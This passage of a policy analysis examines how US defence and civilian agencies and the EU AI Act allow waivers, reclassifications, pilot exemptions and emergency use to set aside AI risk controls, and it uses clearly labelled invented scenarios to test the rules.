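Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but military and intelligence agencies also use AI for other work, such as processing surveillance data. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which sets rules for managing the risks. NSM-25 directed the heads of certain agencies to issue guidance on AI in national security systems. The framework built on that requirement, partly to protect civil rights, privacy and safety.

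This arrangement gave each agency more of the work. The memorandum required each covered agency to have a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board, much as civilian agencies did, according to the technology news site FedScoop. In civilian agencies, the Chief AI Officer may grant waivers. The Pentagon had begun to draft guidance on how its offices should apply the minimum risk practices and certify compliance, according to a Department of Defense compliance statement (2024).

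The framework is almost certainly no longer in force, because the June 2026 memorandum rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but that phrase very likely covers it, since the framework existed to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on American AI adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights and civil liberties in practice.

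The memorandum orders a classified annex and, within 90 days, a replacement policy that follows the civilian rules as closely as is appropriate. Agencies are to revise their own rules after the new guidance appears, so some practices from 2024 may continue for a while. But once a minimum practice has lapsed, an agency can stop following it without a waiver or a record of the decision.

The memorandum does contain one waiver, and its limits are much firmer than those of the weapons waiver. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policy, for instance by keeping the ability to disable a system that the military depends on. An agency head may set up a process for exceptions where national security requires the relationship to continue. Each exception lasts for a set period of at most one year and is subject to "appropriate risk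 mitigation measures and enhanced oversight". The agency head must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

This waiver covers suppliers rather than safety controls, but it shows how a president can delegate exceptions and still track them. Officials who know the work can decide quickly, and the White House learns of each decision while it can still object. The weapons waiver instead relies on the judgement of one very senior person, who has little time and may depend on the requester's summary. But delegation also lets an agency that wants to keep a supplier decide whether it needs to. The memorandum has no rule on renewing exceptions and doesn't require public notice.

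A department could combine the two designs by leaving the decision on an unreviewed weapon with the Deputy Secretary and adding an expiry date, substitute measures and a report to someone outside the department. Under the current public rules, an agency that keeps a disfavoured software supplier faces a stricter deadline than the Pentagon does when it fields an autonomous weapon without the senior review.

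### The case for speed

Soldiers under attack can die if a review keeps a useful weapon from them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change has created a new risk.

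The memo also tells approvers to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, so that operators can use a system while the paperwork continues. These approvals are safer than the waiver in Directive 3000.09 in two respects, since they depend on test results and can have an end date. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which puts more pressure on those who refuse than on those who agree. The engineers at Morton Thiokol similarly felt they had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch.

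Many emergencies don't require the weapons waiver. A base attacked by a drone swarm can use an autonomous defence without senior review, as long as an operator supervises it. The waiver matters more when supervision is impossible or the weapon is for attack. Suppose enemy drone boats kill two sailors a week, and jamming cuts the link between the navy's defensive weapons and their operators. A new weapon that works without the link would prevent half of these deaths, so delaying it for an eight-week review would result in eight more deaths.

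Suppose the weapon has a flaw that the review would find and that kills one bystander every two weeks. If the navy fields the weapon under a waiver, completes the review while using it and fixes the flaw after eight weeks, the waiver saves eight people and the flaw kills four. If the navy never carries out the review and uses the weapon for a year, the flaw kills 26 people, and the waiver still saves only the eight who would have died during a review.

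These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate them so precisely in a real emergency. But skipping a review helps only until the day the review would have finished, while the added risk lasts as long as the weapon is used without one. Urgency is therefore a good reason to start early, but it does little to justify a waiver without an end date. The Deputy Secretary can set an end date, but the waiver clause doesn't require one.

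### What outsiders can check

No use of the waiver is publicly known, though the official statements on the subject are old and vague. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had "been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or that the department had waived the review for any that did.

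Later answers were no clearer. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, an official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The department had just presented the update as part of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader". Human Rights Watch argues that transparency is needed to build trust and allow monitoring. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also finds little transparency and concludes that the department has apparently never used the review.

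The critics are right that outsiders can't tell whether a waiver has never been used or is being used in secret. Outsiders also can't judge whether past needs were really urgent. The department has a fair reason not to discuss particular weapons, because an enemy who knew that a weapon had skipped its review might look for the faults a review would have found. That reason is much weaker for yearly totals of reviews, waivers and expired waivers, which would reveal little about any one weapon and would settle the question that the 2019 statement left open.

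A count of waivers would still miss departures from non-binding rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

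The principles come from a 2021 memo, and the review's director, Alissa Czyz, noted that the memo is not a department instruction. A team can therefore depart from the principles without a waiver. The office that helps teach the principles had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three positions by February 2026.

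## Waivers in US civilian agencies, 2024 to 2026

Civilian agencies of the US government use AI to help review colonoscopies, verify travellers' identities and sort tips about crimes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has twice issued binding rules on how agencies must manage the risks. Young (2024), OMB's director under President Biden, set out the first rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025).

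Both memoranda let an agency's Chief AI Officer waive individual protections for a particular system, and the waiver clause barely changed in 2025. But M-25-21 made it easier for an agency to decide that the protections don't apply to a system at all. In 2026, these decisions were far more visible than waivers.

### The minimum practices

M-24-10 required nine minimum practices for AI that affects safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. During use, the agency had to monitor the system, review its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the operators and keep people involved in decisions with serious consequences. It also had to publish a plain-language description of the system. M-24-10 required six more practices for AI that affects rights,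 including checks for discrimination, notice to people who receive an adverse decision, a chance to have a human reconsider the decision and a way to opt out.

M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to employment, health or critical infrastructure. Seven practices remain: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The notice and the opt-out are no longer separate practices. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must still comment on the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the comments and must sign.

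An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system until it complied. The deadline was 1 December 2024 under the first memorandum and 3 April 2026 under the second. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, which the Biden administration addressed in a separate 2024 framework.

### Grounds for a waiver

Both memoranda use the same wording for the two grounds on which the Chief AI Officer may waive a practice. The first is that meeting the requirement "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". For example, consulting the people a fraud detector is looking for might teach them how to avoid it. The second is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A disaster agency might claim this if a hurricane were three days away and nobody had reviewed its flood-mapping tool. The second ground is much broader because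 the officer decides what is unacceptable.

The Chief AI Officer must put each waiver decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the specific system in its specific context, so a single waiver for all of an agency's chatbots would not qualify. The officer consults other officials but can't delegate the decision to waive a practice. M-25-21 otherwise calls for officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks. A programme manager, for example, may accept the residual risk of a system that follows all seven practices.

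The officer can grant a waiver without OMB's permission. The agency reports the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, so a waiver can be in effect for a month before anyone outside the agency learns of it. The waiver continues whether or not OMB replies. The officer must also keep a central list of waivers and reassess each one if the system's conditions or context change significantly.

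Neither memorandum sets a maximum duration for waivers or requires a compensating control. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment must describe planned measures against expected harm and should refer to any waivers, so a careful agency would record its substitute measures there. That doesn't help if the officer has waived the impact assessment itself.

*Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarises the 208 written submissions that OMB received on the draft of M-24-10. Some commenters thought that the Chief AI Officer would have too much discretion and proposed publishing waiver requests, reviewing waivers periodically, limiting their duration or abolishing them. After considering these proposals, OMB chose to require a yearly certification that each waiver is still valid and a public summary of each waiver with its justification.

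A yearly certification is weaker than an expiry date. A waiver with an expiry date ends if nobody acts, but neither memorandum provides for an uncertified waiver to lapse. Under M-25-21 the officer who granted the waiver also certifies it, so nobody else has to review it each year. Someone who approved an exception last year is likely to find the same reasons convincing this year, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's booster joints.

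Other commenters feared that an agency could waive the requirement to notify people harmed by a decision and thereby avoid notice duties in other laws. OMB replied that the practices supplement existing law. A waiver therefore removes only OMB's own requirement, and any constitutional right to notice remains.

Agencies can add their own checks on waivers. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, a team had to submit a formal request for a waiver, with a risk assessment, to the agency's AI governance board. According to GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025), both the board and the Chief AI Officer had to approve the request. GSA promised to review every waiver routinely, and had granted none when it published the plan. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in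 "exceptional circumstances".

GSA's extra approval is useful because M-24-10 made Chief AI Officers responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. In 2025 the White House described them as "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget's *The White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use*. An official whose success depends on how widely the agency adopts AI has a reason to judge a safety control to be an unacceptable impediment.

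### Extensions and pilots

M-24-10 separately allowed extensions for systems that could not feasibly comply by December 2024. An agency had to apply to OMB before 15 October 2024 and explain why the system could not comply, which measures were already reducing the risk and how the agency would put the missing practices in place. OMB could grant an extension of up to one year and would not renew it.

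The terms for an extension were stricter than those for a waiver. An agency that meant to comply a few months late needed outside approval, mitigations and a plan. If it did not intend to comply with a practice, it needed only its own officer's signature, though the officer had to establish one of the two grounds. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to provide information on both extensions and waivers.

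M-25-21 dropped the extension. Its section on high-impact AI sets a 365-day deadline and has no procedure for requesting more time. But the new deadline in effect gave every agency 16 months more than the old one, without requiring any of them to describe what would reduce the risk in the meantime.

M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots, which are trials of a proposed use. A pilot may run without the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

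- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certificate centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

Some exemption for pilots makes sense, because an agency can't easily test a tool in real conditions without using it. But the memorandum gives no figure for "limited", so a pilot could cover thousands of people or run for a year. M-24-10 had treated pilots as a late stage of testing and exempted only narrower activities, such as controlled tests that an agency ran in order to comply.

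| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Grounds for a waiver | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same |
| Who grants a waiver | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | The same |
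| Maximum length of a waiver | None | None |
| Compensating controls for a waiver | Not required | Not required |
| Review of a waiver | Yearly certification; reassessment after significant changes | The same |
| Report on a waiver to OMB | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Publication | Summary and justification of each waiver, or a statement that there are none | The same |
| Extension | Up to one year from OMB, with mitigations and a plan; no renewal | None |
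| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under four conditions |
| Deciding that a presumed use is outside the rules | Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB sees it on request |

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

By the deadline, agencies also had to publish a summary of each active waiver on their websites. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency that keeps a sensitive use secret must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each. The Pentagon must publish these counts too, although it does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. A similar count would settle the question about autonomous weapons, but M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems.

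For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs showed the most progress. It had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had returned another four high-impact uses to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to those.

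The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses, and its inventory had no information about an appeal process for the other two.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency was still confirming the status of its uses, and its one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. Under M-25-21, both agencies should have stopped using these systems or obtained a waiver for the missing practices.

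The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, did not accept the excuse because everyone had known the deadline for a year. Many of the practices dated from M-24-10, so agencies had had two years to prepare for those.

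FedScoop identified only one waiver. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classed this tool as not high-impact, so it needed neither the review nor a waiver. The department may have classified the tool differently when it granted the waiver, or it may have followed the practices voluntarily. The inventory entry that FedScoop quotes includes no reason or end date for the waiver.

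Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories. The government reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one waiver was identified among these uses. Agencies behind schedule probably used other routes or ran late, since the gaps in the inventories make it hard to believe that agencies were complying well. OMB receives a report on every waiver, so it could publish a full count with the reason for each waiver and its length.

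### Reclassification instead of a waiver

M-25-21 lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. If an agency determines that a listed use does not meet the definition, the minimum practices do not apply to that use. This determination creates a scope gap by official decision and requires much less work than a waiver.

If an agency's tool for ranking benefit claims still lacks an independent review in March 2026, the agency could switch it off or ask its Chief AI Officer for a waiver. A waiver requires a risk assessment, one of the two grounds, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. The agency could also call the tool a pilot, if it can plausibly limit the scale and duration. Or an official could write to the Chief AI Officer that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision. This written explanation would remove all seven practices, while a waiver might remove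 only one, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks.

Reclassification would have saved the agency less effort under M-24-10. The Chief AI Officer had to make the determination personally, after a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days, much as with a waiver. M-25-21 relaxed the rules for determinations but not for waivers, which gave agencies a reason to prefer reclassification. Agencies must still publish a summary and justification of each determination, but OMB's 2025 guidance sets no separate deadline for this, as it does for waiver summaries.

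Some reclassifications are probably correct. FedScoop found that, at the deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and an agency that was too cautious at first should be able to correct the label. But the Department of Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checked how the laboratory's staff use the assistants.

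The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a harder case. Its January 2026 inventory already appeared to make heavy use of such determinations, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The department posted its next inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the two versions:

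| AI use | Change in the July inventory | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | From high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not"; earlier entries on safeguards erased | None |
| A search tool for visa applicants' data | The same downgrade | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for decisions |
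| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE)'s licence plate tool | From deployed back to pilot; entries on safeguards removed | None |
| A Transportation Security Administration screening tool | Raised to high-impact, with details of its safeguards | None |

The licence plate tool had been operating since September 2025. Its safeguards had all been listed as "in-progress", an apparent breach of the April deadline, but ICE then called the tool a pilot, which made it exempt. Piloting such a tool could be reasonable, but a pilot needs limits on scale and duration as well as the Chief AI Officer's certificate, and ICE gave no explanation for the change in the inventory. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wants a written justification for every downgrade. M-25-21 already requires agencies to publish one when they determine that a presumed high-impact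 use is not high-impact.

Agencies most often argue about the word "principal". FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that ICE's investigative arm justifies several determinations by saying that the AI's outputs only support decisions and that staff review them before acting. The first reason follows M-25-21's definition. Staff review is a weaker reason, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An investigator who sees only a system's highest-ranked tips may review each one carefully and still depend on the system's ranking when choosing which cases to open.

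In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service hiring policy, gave similar advice to the whole government. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, under the memo, AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants or checks quality before a job offer is likely not high-impact. M-25-21's definition of high-impact expressly includes effects on access to employment, so the advice is sound only if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for rejecting anyone. Each agency would need to check this for its own tool.

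Agencies differ widely in how they apply the high-impact label. NASA reported 425 AI uses for 2025, one of them high-impact, while Veterans Affairs reported more than 300, including 90 deployed high-impact uses. Their work accounts for much of the difference, since NASA's list includes many research projects and Veterans Affairs treats patients. Still, a low number of waivers is hard to interpret unless the agency also publishes how many uses it has reclassified and why.

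### Homeland Security's prohibited uses

In January 2025, DHS banned some uses of AI outright in Directive 139-08, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. Staff could not rely on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. They also could not use AI for profiling or large-scale surveillance that was unlawful or improper. These controls appeared to be non-waivable, since even good safeguards did not make a prohibited use permissible.

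A revision that took effect in September 2026 kept these prohibitions with few changes but made them waivable. A new clause lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement of the directive or its implementing policies, expressly including the prohibitions, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override law, regulation or governmentwide policy. MeriTalk lists neither a time limit nor a compensating control among the conditions, and Bowman confirms that the clause sets no expiration date.

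Nobody can waive the ban on unlawful surveillance, because the surveillance would remain unlawful. The officer can waive the parts of the directive that go further than the law, such as the ban on surveillance that is lawful but "improper", or the ban on relying solely on AI where no statute requires a human decision. If the use is high-impact, M-25-21 counts as governmentwide policy and still requires human oversight and appeals. The officer could waive those requirements too, but only on M-25-21's two grounds and with a report to OMB.

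This second layer is missing where the stakes may be highest. The DHS directive covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems, but M-25-21 excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. These uses therefore depend more on the directive's own prohibitions, which one official in the department can now set aside.

Critics object mostly to the lack of outside checks. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Bowman said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the clause requires no independent review by the department's privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent officer could write a justification that explains away conflicts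 with other policies.

The critics have in mind, for example, a $125 million contract that ICE awarded in September for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour in advance. The directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of future behaviour. ICE told FedScoop that it would assess whether the contractor's use of AI is consistent with the directive. It did not mention a waiver, but if the assessment found a conflict, the Chief AI Officer could now resolve it with one.

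There is also a reasonable case for flexibility. The administration argues that earlier rules imposed unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions, and people writing a ban can't anticipate every situation. Suppose a hurricane leads to 200,000 applications for emergency aid, and 20,000 of them are accidental duplicates. The directive would not let an AI system reject the duplicates on its own, because refusing benefits requires more than an AI output. At three minutes each, checking the duplicates would take staff 1,000 hours that they could spend on families waiting for money.

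A waiver would help here, and it could be narrow. The officer could limit it to exact duplicates and to 30 days, have staff check a random sample every day, and give anyone whose claim the system rejects a human review within 48 hours. The revised clause permits these conditions but doesn't require them. It would also allow the officer to waive the ban indefinitely for every benefit decision, if no other law or policy prevented it.

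DHS asks more of other agencies than of itself. In July 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems. An agency that wants an exemption, a partial waiver or more time must explain why and describe any other steps it will take to reduce the risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, then approves or denies the request in writing. DHS could use a similar procedure for waivers of its own prohibitions, with its privacy and civil rights offices reviewing the requests.

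## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards under the EU AI Act

A US agency needs its Chief AI Officer's approval before it can drop a required protection. In an emergency, the EU AI Act lets police start using an AI system first and apply for authorisation afterwards, but they must stop if it is refused. Article 46 allows this for systems that have not yet passed a mandatory check, and Article 5 allows it for live facial recognition and similar technology in public places. Neither procedure applies to the general-purpose models behind chatbots, for which the Act has separate duties and a code of practice.

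### The check before use

The Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including identifying people by their faces or other physical features. The requirements include risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. *EU AI Act*, the 2024 text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils these requirements.

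The provider, usually the company that developed the system, often carries out this assessment itself, but in some cases an outside body must do it. Among the purposes listed in the annex, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

### Article 46, step by step

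The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces the full text of Article 46, which lets a country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules, authorise a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The applicant must give exceptional reasons of public security, or of protecting people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. Article 46 sets no maximum number of days, but it requires the assessment to finish "without undue delay".

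The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system already meets the high-risk requirements. Article 46 therefore delays the formal proof of compliance but leaves the requirements in force, which makes it closer to an extension than to a waiver. Koch would call it a dispensation, and the Act calls it a derogation. The condition protects people only if the authority can judge the system properly. The authority may have a few days to reach a conclusion that would take months to support through the full assessment, and it may have to rely on the provider's own documents.

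Police and civil protection authorities can begin without this permission if the situation is urgent. Their grounds are narrower and cover only exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, again "without undue delay", but Article 46 sets no limit in hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs.

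The national authority informs the European Commission and the other member states of each approval, though it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. They have 15 calendar days to object. If a member state objects, or the Commission believes that the approval breaks EU law or that the system does not comply, the Commission consults the country concerned, hears the companies or agencies involved and decides whether the approval is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it.

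If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified, whereas the waiver at the invented company with the sandbox would have ended if the chief risk officer had not responded. The second check under Article 46 therefore works only if someone at the Commission or in another member state reads the notice in time, and without the police details they may find little in it to object to. The system can stay in use during the 15 days and any consultation, because Article 46 has no provision for suspending the authorisation in the meantime.

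AI in medical devices and some other regulated products follows a different route. For these, only the exceptions in the product's own legislation apply.

### The emergency procedure for live biometric identification

Article 5 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Such a system captures people's faces or other features from a distance, compares them with a database and identifies people without significant delay. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions to the ban:

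- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- the search for a suspect in one of the crimes that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

These exceptions are available only in a country whose law permits them, and a country may permit some or none. Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge, or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people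 it targets.

In an emergency, police can begin before they have authorisation and complete registration later. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, restricts this to situations in which it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first. The police must keep the use to the absolute minimum necessary. They must request authorisation without undue delay, within 24 hours at the latest, and explain why they could not request it earlier. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs.

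The main weakness of the procedure is that Article 5 sets a 24-hour deadline for the request but none for the judge's answer. The cameras could keep running for days while the request waits, unless national law prevents it.

### An invented case with both procedures

This invented case takes place in March 2028, when the high-risk requirements should apply to biometric systems. A police force has bought a facial recognition system that first went on sale in January 2028, and an outside body will not finish the conformity assessment until the end of May. National law permits all three exceptions to the ban, and the force has already assessed the effects on fundamental rights.

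At 18:00 on 6 March, an informant reports that a man known to the police will attack travellers at the main railway station within half an hour. The duty judge needs at least an hour to decide. The police switch the system on at 18:20 and now need two approvals, one for the system under Article 46 and one for this use of it under Article 5.

| Time | Article 5: the judge | Article 46: the market surveillance authority |
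|---|---|---|
| 6 March, 18:20 | Police start identifying people without authorisation | Police put the unassessed system into service without authorisation |
| 6 March, 19:10 | The system flags a different man, and officers arrest him | |
| 7 March, 09:00 | Police send the request and explain why they could not ask earlier | Police send the request |
| 7 March, 16:00 | The judge refuses; police stop and delete the data | No decision yet |
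| 7 March, 18:20 | Last moment at which police could have sent the request | No fixed limit |
| 10 March | | The authority authorises the system until 31 May and informs the Commission and the other states |
| 25 March | | The 15 days end without an objection |

The judge accepts that the threat was real. But the police had loaded photographs of 400 wanted people into the system instead of just the suspect's, so they were not using it only to confirm the identity of one targeted person. The man they arrested was on the list for a minor theft.

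The two decisions are compatible because police can misuse a system that meets every technical requirement. The police may keep the system for another emergency, but they will need a judge's authorisation for that use too. If the judge had approved the search but the authority had refused the system, for example because its matches were too inaccurate, the police would still have had to stop using it and discard the results.

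### What a refusal can and cannot undo

The deletion mostly helps the people who just walked past the cameras. Suppose 60,000 people passed through the station before the judge's decision. The police must erase the captured faces and the comparison results, so nobody can later use them to work out who was travelling that evening.

But if the system wrongly flags one person in 10,000, officers may have stopped six innocent people by then, and deleting a false match does not undo a missed train or a search in front of strangers. The speed of the decision therefore matters as much as the power to refuse. Had the judge decided after two hours, when perhaps 10,000 people had passed, the expected number of innocent people stopped would have been one.

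The officers have also already arrested the man, held him overnight and learned where he was. The Act prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. The officers checked the man's papers against a warrant before arresting him, so they can argue that the arrest had a separate basis. Neither Article 5 nor the recital mentions evidence that police find by following up a match, such as messages on a phone seized during the arrest. National courts would probably have to decide whether prosecutors can use it.

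Police may also be able to keep some of the images. According to the European Commission's text of the recital, they need not delete input legally acquired under another law, which could include the station's ordinary security recordings. Officers might search those recordings later. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats this "post" identification separately and that the Article 5 ban covers only live identification. A short delay still counts as live, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but different rules apply to a search the following week.

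Article 46 requires less deletion than Article 5. If approval is refused, police must discard the "results and outputs", but the clause does not mention the input data.

Immediate deletion can harm someone the police treated badly. A traveller stopped by mistake may need the record of the false match to support a complaint, and an auditor may need it to measure how often the system fails. The force could keep a record of the times, the number of matches and stops, and the judge's reasons, without faces or names. Article 5 already requires that the market surveillance and data protection authorities be notified of each use, and they could ask for these figures.

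### The argument over the exception

Civil liberties groups fear that the exceptions will gradually replace the ban. In February 2023, during negotiations on the Act, CDT Europe, which wanted a ban on untargeted live identification, warned that police facial recognition would "effectively become the rule and not the exception" unless members of the European Parliament resisted (Biometric Update, *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*). The Parliament backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance that June, but the December 2023 compromise departed from this position (Biometric Update, *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*).

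A camera has to scan every face in a crowd to find one person, so when police use the emergency procedure, they have already scanned thousands of people before a judge considers whether it was justified. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, suggests that campaigners challenge the authorisation in court if a country permits the technology.

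Legislators allowed both exceptions because waiting can cause harm. According to the recital on Article 46 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, rapid access to innovative technologies may be crucial for people's health and safety, the environment and society as a whole. The recital on live identification states that police sometimes cannot obtain authorisation in time. For example, an abductor could leave a station with a child before a judge has read the request.

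This is a good reason to let police begin, but not to let them continue for days without a decision on their request, just as an urgent need for a weapon does not justify a waiver without an end date. A country could meet much of the objection by keeping a judge on call at all hours and requiring police to switch the cameras off if nobody has approved their use within a day. Police who could reach a judge in ten minutes would also find it harder to claim that asking first was impossible. These measures would not satisfy people who oppose live identification even with a judge's prior approval, since the system would still scan everyone.

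### What applies in October 2026

The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from the German workplace safety body KAN, gives this date. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements but left the Article 5 emergency procedure and Article 46 unchanged.

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 5 ban on live identification, with its exceptions and emergency procedure | 2 February 2025; police can use the exceptions only where national law permits |
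| Article 46 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the purposes in the annex | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

Article 46 is therefore in force but has almost no practical use yet. No provider has to prove that a system meets the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so none needs permission to postpone the proof. The amendments also postponed Article 27, which governs the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that police must complete before a judge can authorise live identification. Police should probably complete the assessment anyway, because Article 5 makes it a condition of the authorisation.

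The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. In effect, it gave every provider an extension, and the amendments do not require substitute measures for these systems in the meantime. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

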